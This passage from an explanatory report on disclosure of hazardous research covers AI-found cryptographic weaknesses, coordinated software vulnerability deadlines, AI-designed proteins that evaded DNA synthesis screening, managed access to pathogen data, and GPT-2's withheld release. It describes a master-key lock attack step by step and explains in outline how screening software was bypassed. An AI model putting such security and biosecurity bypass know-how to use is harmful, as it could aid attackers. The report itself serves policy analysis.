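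Replacement takes much longer than most software updates. Federal agencies are to complete as much of the change as feasible by 31 December 2030, and Britain's overall target is 2035. Some devices check their software with signatures built into the hardware, so owners may have to buy new equipment.

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so messages sent before an agency replaces its encryption remain at risk afterward. If an agency finishes its migration at the end of 2030 and its last messages under the old system must stay private for ten years, the old encryption has to hold until the end of 2040, about 14 years from now. If the withheld method leads to a practical attack, adversaries must not obtain it before then. Differential cryptanalysis stayed exclusive to those who first discovered it for more than 14 years, but RSA encryption did so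 for only four.

A company that migrates by mid-2027 still needs about ten and a half years of protection for similar messages, and no update can protect copies already taken. Withholding the method is therefore better at preventing forged signatures during the migration than at protecting secrets that must last for decades.

Naming the affected algorithms without explaining the attack would be a compromise. It would help hospitals and small companies that cannot replace everything at once decide what to change first, but it would also show rivals what to attack. The case for naming the algorithms strengthens as more of the important systems migrate and as it becomes more likely that others have found the weaknesses.

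### The return of government review

The NSA is considering tighter control of such research. According to The Block's summary of the Reuters report, its proposals include:

- security clearances for people in AI companies who do sensitive cryptographic work;
- limits on commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers;
- a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result.

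Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) inferred from the joint statement that tests were continuing. Both accounts could be partly right, because heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency wanted only small teams to do the work, in close coordination with it.

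The first look resembles the 1981 scheme, except that the earlier scheme was voluntary for authors. It would be easier to run in one respect, because the NSA would deal with the few companies that have the strongest models instead of professors at many universities. But it could do nothing about a laboratory abroad, and clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers and students that academic cryptography depends on.

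The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American systems may help it read foreign messages. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious, since the agency promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator used to make keys, which became part of a NIST standard. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed from the published design that the generator could contain a back door, and documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that it did. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. In December 2026, however, the NSA urged people to abandon the vulnerable systems, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep exploiting them for as long as possible.

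### Who can check a withheld discovery

American officials and the NCSC are convinced that the withheld discovery is real, and some companies have also received information about it. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed on something important but could not yet give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Whitehouse has not said publicly whether British experts reproduced the result or examined evidence from the Americans. Agreement among several informed organisations is good evidence that the discovery is real, but much weaker evidence of how close it is to a practical attack.

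People who haven't been briefed have to make expensive decisions on trust. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said the cryptography used by the computers that confirm its transactions was "no longer comfortably safe". He complained about having to rely on "whisper networks" and on AI laboratories not to hide attacks. Ethereum's developers can change its cryptography without seeing the attack, but they can't tell whether they have months or years to do it.

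A laboratory can prove an ability without revealing the method. For example, it could solve a public challenge, as Anthropic did with the HAWK keys, and anyone could check the answer. But a solved challenge shows which algorithm is broken, and a weakness that still takes too much computing power to exploit may not produce an answer.

A laboratory could also publish a hash of its paper, a short fingerprint that would later prove it had the text on that date. A carelessly made hash can reveal what was hashed. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper without adding random text to it, and by the next morning somebody had recovered the title. Even a secure hash would show only that the laboratory had the paper on that date, not whether the attack in it works.

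Confidential review by independent experts is more promising. More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November to examine advances in code-breaking and advise on their disclosure. They assessed the lattice results and published their conclusions on the same day as Anthropic's papers, so other cryptographers could compare the assessment with the evidence. If such a group examined the withheld weaknesses, the public would still have to trust its members but would no longer depend only on companies and intelligence agencies.

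Independent reviewers would need time as well as access. Two researchers spent nearly a month verifying one of Anthropic's July methods, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*. Reviewers would also have to judge what a correct result means in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that even a formally verified proof does not establish the security consequences people attribute to it. On 3 December, two days before the joint statement, Knodel concluded from the lattice papers that there was plenty of time to continue the migration. That was reasonable given the published evidence, but the companies had withheld the findings that made the migration more urgent.

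The review group also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. This information would help defenders choose a replacement and give attackers little beyond advice on where not to look. The companies say the new standards do not share the withheld weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check that. Hybrid systems would give some protection if the companies are wrong, because they combine ciphers based on different mathematics and an attacker has to break both. The group had already encouraged their use in its November statement on the lattice papers.

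## Software vulnerabilities and disclosure deadlines

OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their attacks on current cryptography while operators replace the vulnerable systems. Researchers who find a flaw in an ordinary program also keep it private at first, but many promise to publish it on a fixed date. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the vendor (the company or volunteers responsible for the program) time to repair the flaw but no power to stop publication.

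### From private report to technical details

The process usually has four steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it.
2. The vendor checks the report, then writes and tests a correction, called a patch, before the deadline.
3. The vendor releases the patch with a public notice telling users to install it. If the deadline passes first, the researcher publishes anyway.
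4. The researcher publishes the technical details, sometimes a few weeks after the patch so that users have time to update.

A coordinator can help when a researcher cannot reach the vendor or when a flaw affects many vendors' products. The best known is CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC 2000). Government Technology reported that it would still not release exploits, which are programs that demonstrate an attack.

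CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that a 45-day deadline is hard for a large organisation to meet. But if no responsible body publishes, frustrated researchers often release flaws themselves to force vendors to act, sometimes with working attack code. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

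Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set vendors a 90-day deadline to fix each flaw, after which the team would publish the details. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish. Under that approach, many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of the 2,131 flaws reported under the 90-day deadline before the team published them. The team allowed an extra 14 days if a patch was nearly ready, but only 7 days in total if attackers were already using the flaw. It made other exceptions in just ten cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors.

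A vendor has an interest in hiding its product's faults, much as a sponsor may want to suppress an unwelcome result. A 90-day deadline stops the vendor from blocking publication without requiring the researcher to publish at once. Even Carnegie Mellon's rule on restricted research would permit that wait, because it allows delays of up to six months.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began giving public notice within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice would include the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline. The team would withhold technical details until later.

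The notice was mainly for companies that build products from other companies' software. A chip maker may fix a driver months before phone manufacturers pass the fix on to their customers. If the manufacturers know a report exists, they can ask for the patch and prepare to distribute it. Willis thought the notice would not help attackers, because every moderately complex program has flaws.

That judgement was reasonable for one report about a large product, but a list of many reports reveals more. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 25 unresolved reports about the code Apple devices use to read image files. An attacker with a capable AI model could use this list to decide where to search for vulnerabilities.

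The list also gives some evidence that Google applies its deadlines to its own products. Five of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix concerned Google's Android software or Pixel phones.

### What studies of disclosure found

Project Zero's figures show that vendors usually meet its deadlines, but not how they would have behaved without them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to estimate how publicly disclosing a flaw affects patching. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, disclosure would raise it to about 5 per cent and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20.

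Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects patched faster than companies with private code. The study was not an experiment, so differences between flaws may partly explain which ones were published early. Still, its result fits Project Zero's experience that vendors act faster when they expect publicity.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied how disclosure affects attacks, using records from honeypots, decoy computers that log attempts to break in. Flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks on average than flaws that were secret or unpatched. Attacks jumped when a vendor patched a secret flaw and then gradually declined, whereas they fell when it patched a flaw that was already public and later slowly increased again.

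These results suggest that attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what the vendor changed, and attack people who have not yet updated. However, a decoy computer records only attempted attacks, which may do no harm if the target is patched.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare immediate disclosure with giving vendors time to fix a flaw first. After immediate disclosure, attacks began spreading sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but their total volume was slightly lower. The volume may have been lower because defenders also reacted faster, or because attackers moved on once the flaw became well known.

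Together, the studies support deadlines. Vendors fix flaws faster when they expect publication, but publishing without warning lets attackers start earlier. The studies don't show that 45 or 90 days is the best interval, or that disclosure always increases the number of attacks. All three used data from before AI models could find flaws and write attacks.

### Why the same deadline would fail for locks

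Disclosure deadlines suit software because vendors can usually repair a flaw cheaply and send users the patch quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers can usually find a software flaw more easily than they can make a scientific discovery, so keeping a flaw secret protects users less.

The master-key attack of 2003 had no such remedy. Matt Blaze published the method in *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks*. A key opens a common lock by lifting each of its pins to the right height. In a master-keyed lock, most pins have two correct heights, one for the ordinary key and one for the master, and the lock also accepts a key that combines heights from both.

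An attacker can therefore work on one pin at a time. They make copies of the ordinary key, changing only the height at the first position, until one opens the lock. That new height belongs to the master key. They repeat this at the other positions and combine the results. With six pins and ten possible heights for each, there are a million possible keys, but the attacker needs at most 54 trials, nine for each pin.

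Giving lock manufacturers 90 days' notice would have achieved little. They could have sold better locks to new customers, but the threat of publicity could not have made replacing the locks already in buildings much cheaper or faster.

Publication still had some value as a warning. Blaze later learned that some locksmiths already knew the method, while many of their customers did not. An owner who read the paper could take the most sensitive rooms off the master-key system. That benefit justified also informing dishonest tenants only if enough owners acted on the warning, and nobody measured how many did.

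Some computer flaws are more like those in the locks than those in an ordinary program, because no single vendor can fix them quickly. Examples are Spectre and Meltdown, which were disclosed after a long delay, and flaws in technical standards, for which CERT/CC makes an exception to its disclosure deadline.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that build or protect important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

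Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) explained that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's. Anthropic expected others to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to use the time before then. It managed access to the model and set no deadline for releasing it, but the flaws the model found were subject to coordinated disclosure, with a deadline for publishing them.

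Anthropic at first also required partners to keep their findings within the programme, which could have left other users of a flawed component unaware of the danger. Lawmakers objected that such limits could hinder wider defensive work, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source projects and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure practices. The new rule still did not require partners to disclose anything.

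In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, to the programme's existing 50 or so partners (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Managed access gave defenders an advantage, but the US government could interrupt it. According to Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), the government forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a version with more safeguards offline on 12 June, and access returned only on 30 June.

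By October, vetted security teams could apply for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's most powerful AI models. The least restricted tier was for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. CNA also reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true number to be much higher.

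### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. Anthropic gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

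Not every report went through the same stages, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without review by an outside firm. Only about one in eight of the reported flaws had a known patch. Finding flaws had become much faster than checking and repairing them, and users benefit only after that work is done.

How quickly flaws were fixed depended heavily on who owned the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Companies using another Anthropic model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own programs in three weeks. Many open-source projects rely on volunteer maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but many reported flaws were still unpatched.

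VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with Anthropic's total of 629. The ledger withholds most details until a disclosure deadline has passed, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity also linked 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two of them.

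Garrity takes the second figure as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that private reporting worked, because maintainers patched the flaws before attackers learned of them. We would expect low use by attackers in either case.

His evidence about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic's OSS Scanner checks the code of projects that ask for it and sends findings directly to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 such reports. They had confirmed six as minor, had not yet assessed nine, and had spent time on 19 that they decided were not security flaws.

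Anthropic has also struggled to keep its publication promise. In June VulnCheck found ten flaws that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave maintainers another 30 days before it would publish them. The delay protected users of unpatched programs, but vendors have less reason to hurry if they expect extensions.

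Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it reports the flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how readers can later compare the full report with the hash. The hash doesn't help maintainers fix the flaw, but it makes Anthropic's record easier to check while the details remain secret.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both decided that a 90-day disclosure deadline had become too long. Silvanovich (2026) gives two reasons in *Policy and Disclosure*: attackers with AI models are more likely to find the same flaw independently, and they can turn a patch into an attack so quickly that Project Zero now treats the delay as roughly zero.

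| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline until now | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Details of a patched flaw | At the same deadline | Usually 30 days after the patch |
| Flaws already under attack | Separate Google policy | 7 days |

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1 per cent chance each week of rediscovering a flaw that a researcher has reported. Their chance of finding it is then 4 per cent within four weeks and 12 per cent within 13 weeks. If AI raised the weekly chance to 10 per cent, those figures would rise to 34 and 75 per cent, and attackers would usually find the flaw before a 90-day disclosure window ended.

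A shorter deadline reduces the danger only if vendors work faster. If a vendor needs eight weeks regardless of the deadline, publishing the flaw after four gives attackers four weeks to exploit it before a fix is ready. Project Zero's public list suggests that many vendors are not ready for such a short deadline. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that it listed as resolved by early November, only 19 had taken 30 days or less. This share overstates how quickly vendors work because it excludes reports that were still open.

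Project Zero is reducing its deadline gradually because vendors warned that an abrupt change would expose users, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Vendors also feared having to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws reported by others. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

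Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) aims to reduce the strain on maintainers by committing to suggest patches where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It also allows more time for critical infrastructure and changes to technical standards. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no default deadline, because OpenAI expected AI to find more complex flaws that would take longer to repair. Having no deadline puts less pressure on maintainers but also gives slow vendors less reason to act.

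Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether to delay publishing details after a patch appears. Project Zero tried a single 90-day deadline, then in 2021 began waiting another 30 days after a patch. It has now returned to the single deadline, arguing that attackers can reconstruct the details from the patch and that waiting creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic waits 30 days to give users time to update.

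Project Zero is probably right about well-equipped attackers who watch important programs closely. The delay may still slow less capable attackers, or those interested in obscure programs. It also puts defenders who cannot install a patch immediately at a disadvantage, because they may need the details to recognise an attack.

### Reporting to authorities under EU law

Governments can also require disclosure without making anything public. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU, has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using.

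A manufacturer that learns of such an attack must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. It must also inform affected users, but it does not have to publish instructions that would help others repeat the attack.

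A report to officials helps them warn other countries and organise a response, but it doesn't let independent researchers check the manufacturer's account. The 24-hour duty also doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited. Project Zero's deadline would still apply, and it would put pressure on the manufacturer before an attack.

The Act has separate rules for publication. From December 2027, manufacturers must have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. They must also publish information about flaws they have repaired, but may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch if publishing earlier would be too risky. The Act sets no general deadline for publishing unrepaired flaws.

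In 2023, while legislators were still debating the Act, dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter. They feared that government agencies would collect details of unpatched flaws and that spies or criminals might obtain them. Some agencies might also use the flaws for surveillance. Manufacturers have to report only flaws already under attack, which limits the collection, but attackers have shown that they can use those flaws.

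## DNA synthesis screening and restricted access to research data

Software researchers usually publish the details of a flaw once the vendor has had time to repair it. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team published a paper on a flaw in biosecurity software but withheld the most sensitive data and code even after the repair. Researchers who want this material must apply to a non-profit organisation.

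Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered the genetic instructions for a toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns a computer design into physical material. AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins exposed a weakness in the checks. In an early trial with four suppliers, virtually all the potentially harmful sequences got through, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). Suppliers received software patches before the public learned of the weakness. The researchers' project page, *The Paraphrase Project*, reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the natural protein.

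### From a private warning to a paper in *Science*

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began the work in 2023 as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Their technical report is dated 27 October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told them they probably did not want to distribute it.

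Horvitz recounts in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that a small group at the workshop recognised the problem as a "zero-day", a flaw that defenders do not yet have a fix for. The researchers then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test the software and develop patches. They delayed public disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the patches. The paper, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the technical report.

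Horvitz mentions no deadline like the one Project Zero sets for software vendors. A deadline may have been less necessary because the suppliers were helping with the tests and had little reason to hide the flaw.

Before publication, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to release. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work; others wanted to leave out anything that might help an attacker. The team compromised by publishing the main findings and a supplementary file, and restricting access to some of the data and code.

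*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives a more specific idea of the restricted material in a case study of an unnamed organisation whose research closely matches this study. The organisation held the code of a design tool, altered sequences with information on whether they were likely to work, and records of which sequences the screening software had caught or missed. Those records would help a supplier improve its software, but would also help somebody trying to get an order past it.

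Withholding the data cannot stop every attacker, because the team used open-source design software that other experts can obtain. It mainly hinders people who could use the data but could not produce it themselves, the group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone".

There is still reason for caution after the patches, because laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA without a supplier. James Diggans, one of the paper's authors, wants several layers of control and points out in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the makers of these machines can screen their customers too.

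### How IBBIS controls access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the restricted material. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) had recommended something close to this managed access. It advised scientists to consider how much a disclosure would help good and bad actors, and to choose the form that most disadvantages the bad ones. The 2012 plan to redact the bird flu papers had failed partly because nobody had a working system for managing access.

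A researcher applies to IBBIS with proof of identity, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

The agreement varies because IBBIS sorts the material into several tiers by hazard. The lowest contains low-risk summaries, the middle ones contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains critical software. An applicant who needs only a summary should therefore not receive the software. In its description of the scheme, Microsoft does not say how many tiers there are or how many people have applied and been admitted, so outsiders cannot tell what share of applicants the committee rejects.

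Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment of undisclosed size to fund the scheme permanently. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. IBBIS can also open the material to everyone when the risks subside, but Microsoft gives no date or criteria for that decision.

Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. It let the Microsoft team publish its conclusions while a lasting institution controlled access to the rest. Scientists had withheld details in earlier cases, such as the genetic sequence of a newly discovered botulinum toxin, but they had handled each case separately.

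### A proposal for new pathogen data

In February 2026, *Science* published a proposal to apply managed access much more widely, to new data on dangerous viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain it in detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They worry that AI models trained on such data could help someone design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say more narrowly that the researchers supported data controls against harmful uses of AI, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Their support is good evidence that scientists are concerned, but not that they agree on these particular rules.

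The proposal has five "Biosecurity Data Levels":

| Level | Examples of new data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species | Users with accredited identities |
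| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with more dangerous traits than natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

Existing data would stay open, because nobody can recall them from the internet. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They would still place light controls on ordinary virus sequences, which fall under Level 1 and which many biologists now share routinely.

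The proposal depends on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus variant does are especially useful for training dangerous models. Its authors expect this to be true but acknowledge that they need to test it. There is some evidence that training data matter. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two biological AI models, left out certain virus data, and the models did worse on virus tasks. When some of the proposal's authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, its predictions about such viruses improved.

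This experiment also shows a weakness in the plan, because anyone with an open model and existing public data can do the same. Some models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from its sequence alone. If future models can learn enough from old sequences, restricting new measurements will achieve little, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would then need revising. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the field, cites experts who doubt that leaving out pathogen data would prevent dangerous abilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

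Sharing virus data also has well-established benefits, and the World Health Organization considers it crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the problem of delay in the first weeks of a new disease. Scientists may need to compare sequences from several countries to recognise an outbreak, and an exemption for outbreaks would help only after they had done so. Letting laboratories release data before seeking confirmation would avoid this delay, but a researcher could abuse such a rule.

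### Why health records are an imperfect model

Bloomfield and colleagues draw on rules for medical privacy, under which scientists can study sensitive records without publishing them. In England, researchers analyse patients' health records through a secure system called OpenSAFELY. They send their code to the system instead of downloading the records, and they can take out only results that pass a check. Bloomfield and colleagues would use similar systems for levels 3 and 4.

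The analogy works well for controlling access to a dataset but less well for publishing what researchers learn from it. A medical team can report that a drug increases the risk of a stroke without identifying any patient. With virus data, the general pattern may itself be dangerous. A model that has learned which changes make a virus spread more easily could be dangerous even if nobody can extract any of the original records from it. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data.

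Virus data therefore has no equivalent of removing names from personal records. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting models trained on the most hazardous data, and have reviewers check other results for dangerous sequences or instructions. A scientist could complete a project in the secure system but be unable to release its main product, a problem that privacy concerns rarely cause.

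Privacy controls also have a mixed record. Committees of NIH employees decide who may use human genetic data. Their decisions can take months, and scientists have complained that some seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected that a new NIH draft treated all types of data alike, whatever their privacy risk, because NIH had based it on national security rules. FABBS wanted tiers, which Bloomfield and colleagues propose for viruses, but tiers help only if officials put most data in the lower ones.

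To avoid NIH's problems, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write objective rules so researchers could classify a project before collecting data. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would examine the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover private laboratories, which many American biosafety policies leave out.

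### Replication, fairness and leaks

Managed access makes replication harder but not impossible. Most readers of the *Science* paper cannot rerun the full study, but IBBIS can grant access to an independent team that wants to check it. Carter and Butchello recommend that gatekeepers accept peer review and reproduction as legitimate reasons for access. If the team's results differ, the non-disclosure terms may still prevent it from showing publicly why.

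Authors who want to restrict access to hazardous data also have to persuade journals, because most require open data and tools. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with publishers over what to release. A scientist who cannot reach an agreement may have to choose between publishing hazardous data and not publishing the study.

Gatekeepers who look for signs of legitimacy, such as an institutional email address, a long list of papers or a large grant, put poorer institutions at a disadvantage. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have none of these, even when requesting the same dataset for the same purpose as a professor at a famous university who has all three. Carter and Butchello found that such criteria often favour established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South, and some of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria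 or human reviewers instead of automatic checks.

Developers of AI models can reduce the disadvantage by running the models on their own computers and letting people use them over the internet. Users then need less equipment and expertise than they would to run a downloaded copy, and developers can watch for suspicious requests. But someone has to pay for the computers and staff. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure system for small laboratories, with user fees to help cover running costs. Microsoft's endowment should keep IBBIS from depending on fees.

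Managed access can increase sharing where data are not already open, because a laboratory that now shares with nobody might agree to share with vetted users. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) recommends it partly because American biological data are scattered across separate systems that work poorly together.

Those users have to trust the gatekeeper. IBBIS is better placed than Microsoft to judge critics of Microsoft's study, but Microsoft pays for the scheme, and Horvitz describes no right of appeal. A government host would have other problems. Carter and Butchello report that foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the American government, and that some researchers fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal their interests. Either kind of host would be easier to trust if it published its reasons for refusing requests and let an outside body hear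 appeals.

Even an honest gatekeeper cannot prevent every leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved user has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the material in any year. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 18 per cent with 20 users and about 86 per cent with 200. Admitting more people improves replication and fairness but also increases the risk of leaks.

The arrangement would still have some value after a leak, because the delay may have given suppliers time to improve their software, and a user with access to one tier cannot leak the others. Secure computing environments reduce the risk further, because users never receive a copy of the data. IBBIS appears to have less protection against leaks, since its approved users receive data after signing an agreement, and although a court may punish someone who breaks that agreement, it cannot retrieve the files.

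There is little experience to show how well managed access for biosecurity works. A month after the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published Carter and Butchello's framework, NTI's Jaime Yassif wrote that the organisation still planned to define risk tiers and build a demonstration platform for AI models.

### Whether the paper passes the publication test

The Microsoft study would probably comply with a rule like the University of Wisconsin's. McKelvey advised the researchers not to distribute their first report, but Horvitz's account does not suggest that an official could forbid it. The team seems to have chosen what to withhold, although Horvitz does not say whether Microsoft could have overruled its employees. The study would not comply with a duty to publish like CERN's, because findings that only approved applicants can read are not generally available.

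A university team that later obtained the restricted material would have to accept non-disclosure terms. Wisconsin might then refuse the project under a rule meant to protect scrutiny, even if the project's purpose was to check Microsoft's results.

American export law exempts the article as fundamental research, but it probably doesn't exempt data the team means to keep restricted. The organisation in Carter and Butchello's case study expected to need legal help with export controls before it could share its material.

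A yes-or-no rule is therefore too crude for a study with an open article and restricted data. A research office would learn more by asking who can withhold each part, who can obtain it and what would lead to its release. It could then accept a restriction that the researchers chose because of a specific hazard and that has a review date and a right of appeal, but refuse a contract that lets a sponsor suppress the results indefinitely.

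## GPT-2 and the publication rules for AI papers

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model because of possible misuse. This was the first well-known case of an AI company breaking with the field's habit of open release for that reason, and it came more than six years before Microsoft's researchers restricted part of their biosecurity study.

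OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and the model could continue a given opening for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, its training code and its training data. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

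OpenAI presented the decision as its own, so a university applying the publication test would have found no outside sponsor to object to. But outsiders had little way to judge the company's motives. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite a prominent critic, Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI gave outsiders more reason for doubt by showing journalists the full model while giving researchers who worked on defences only a weaker version, according to The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*.

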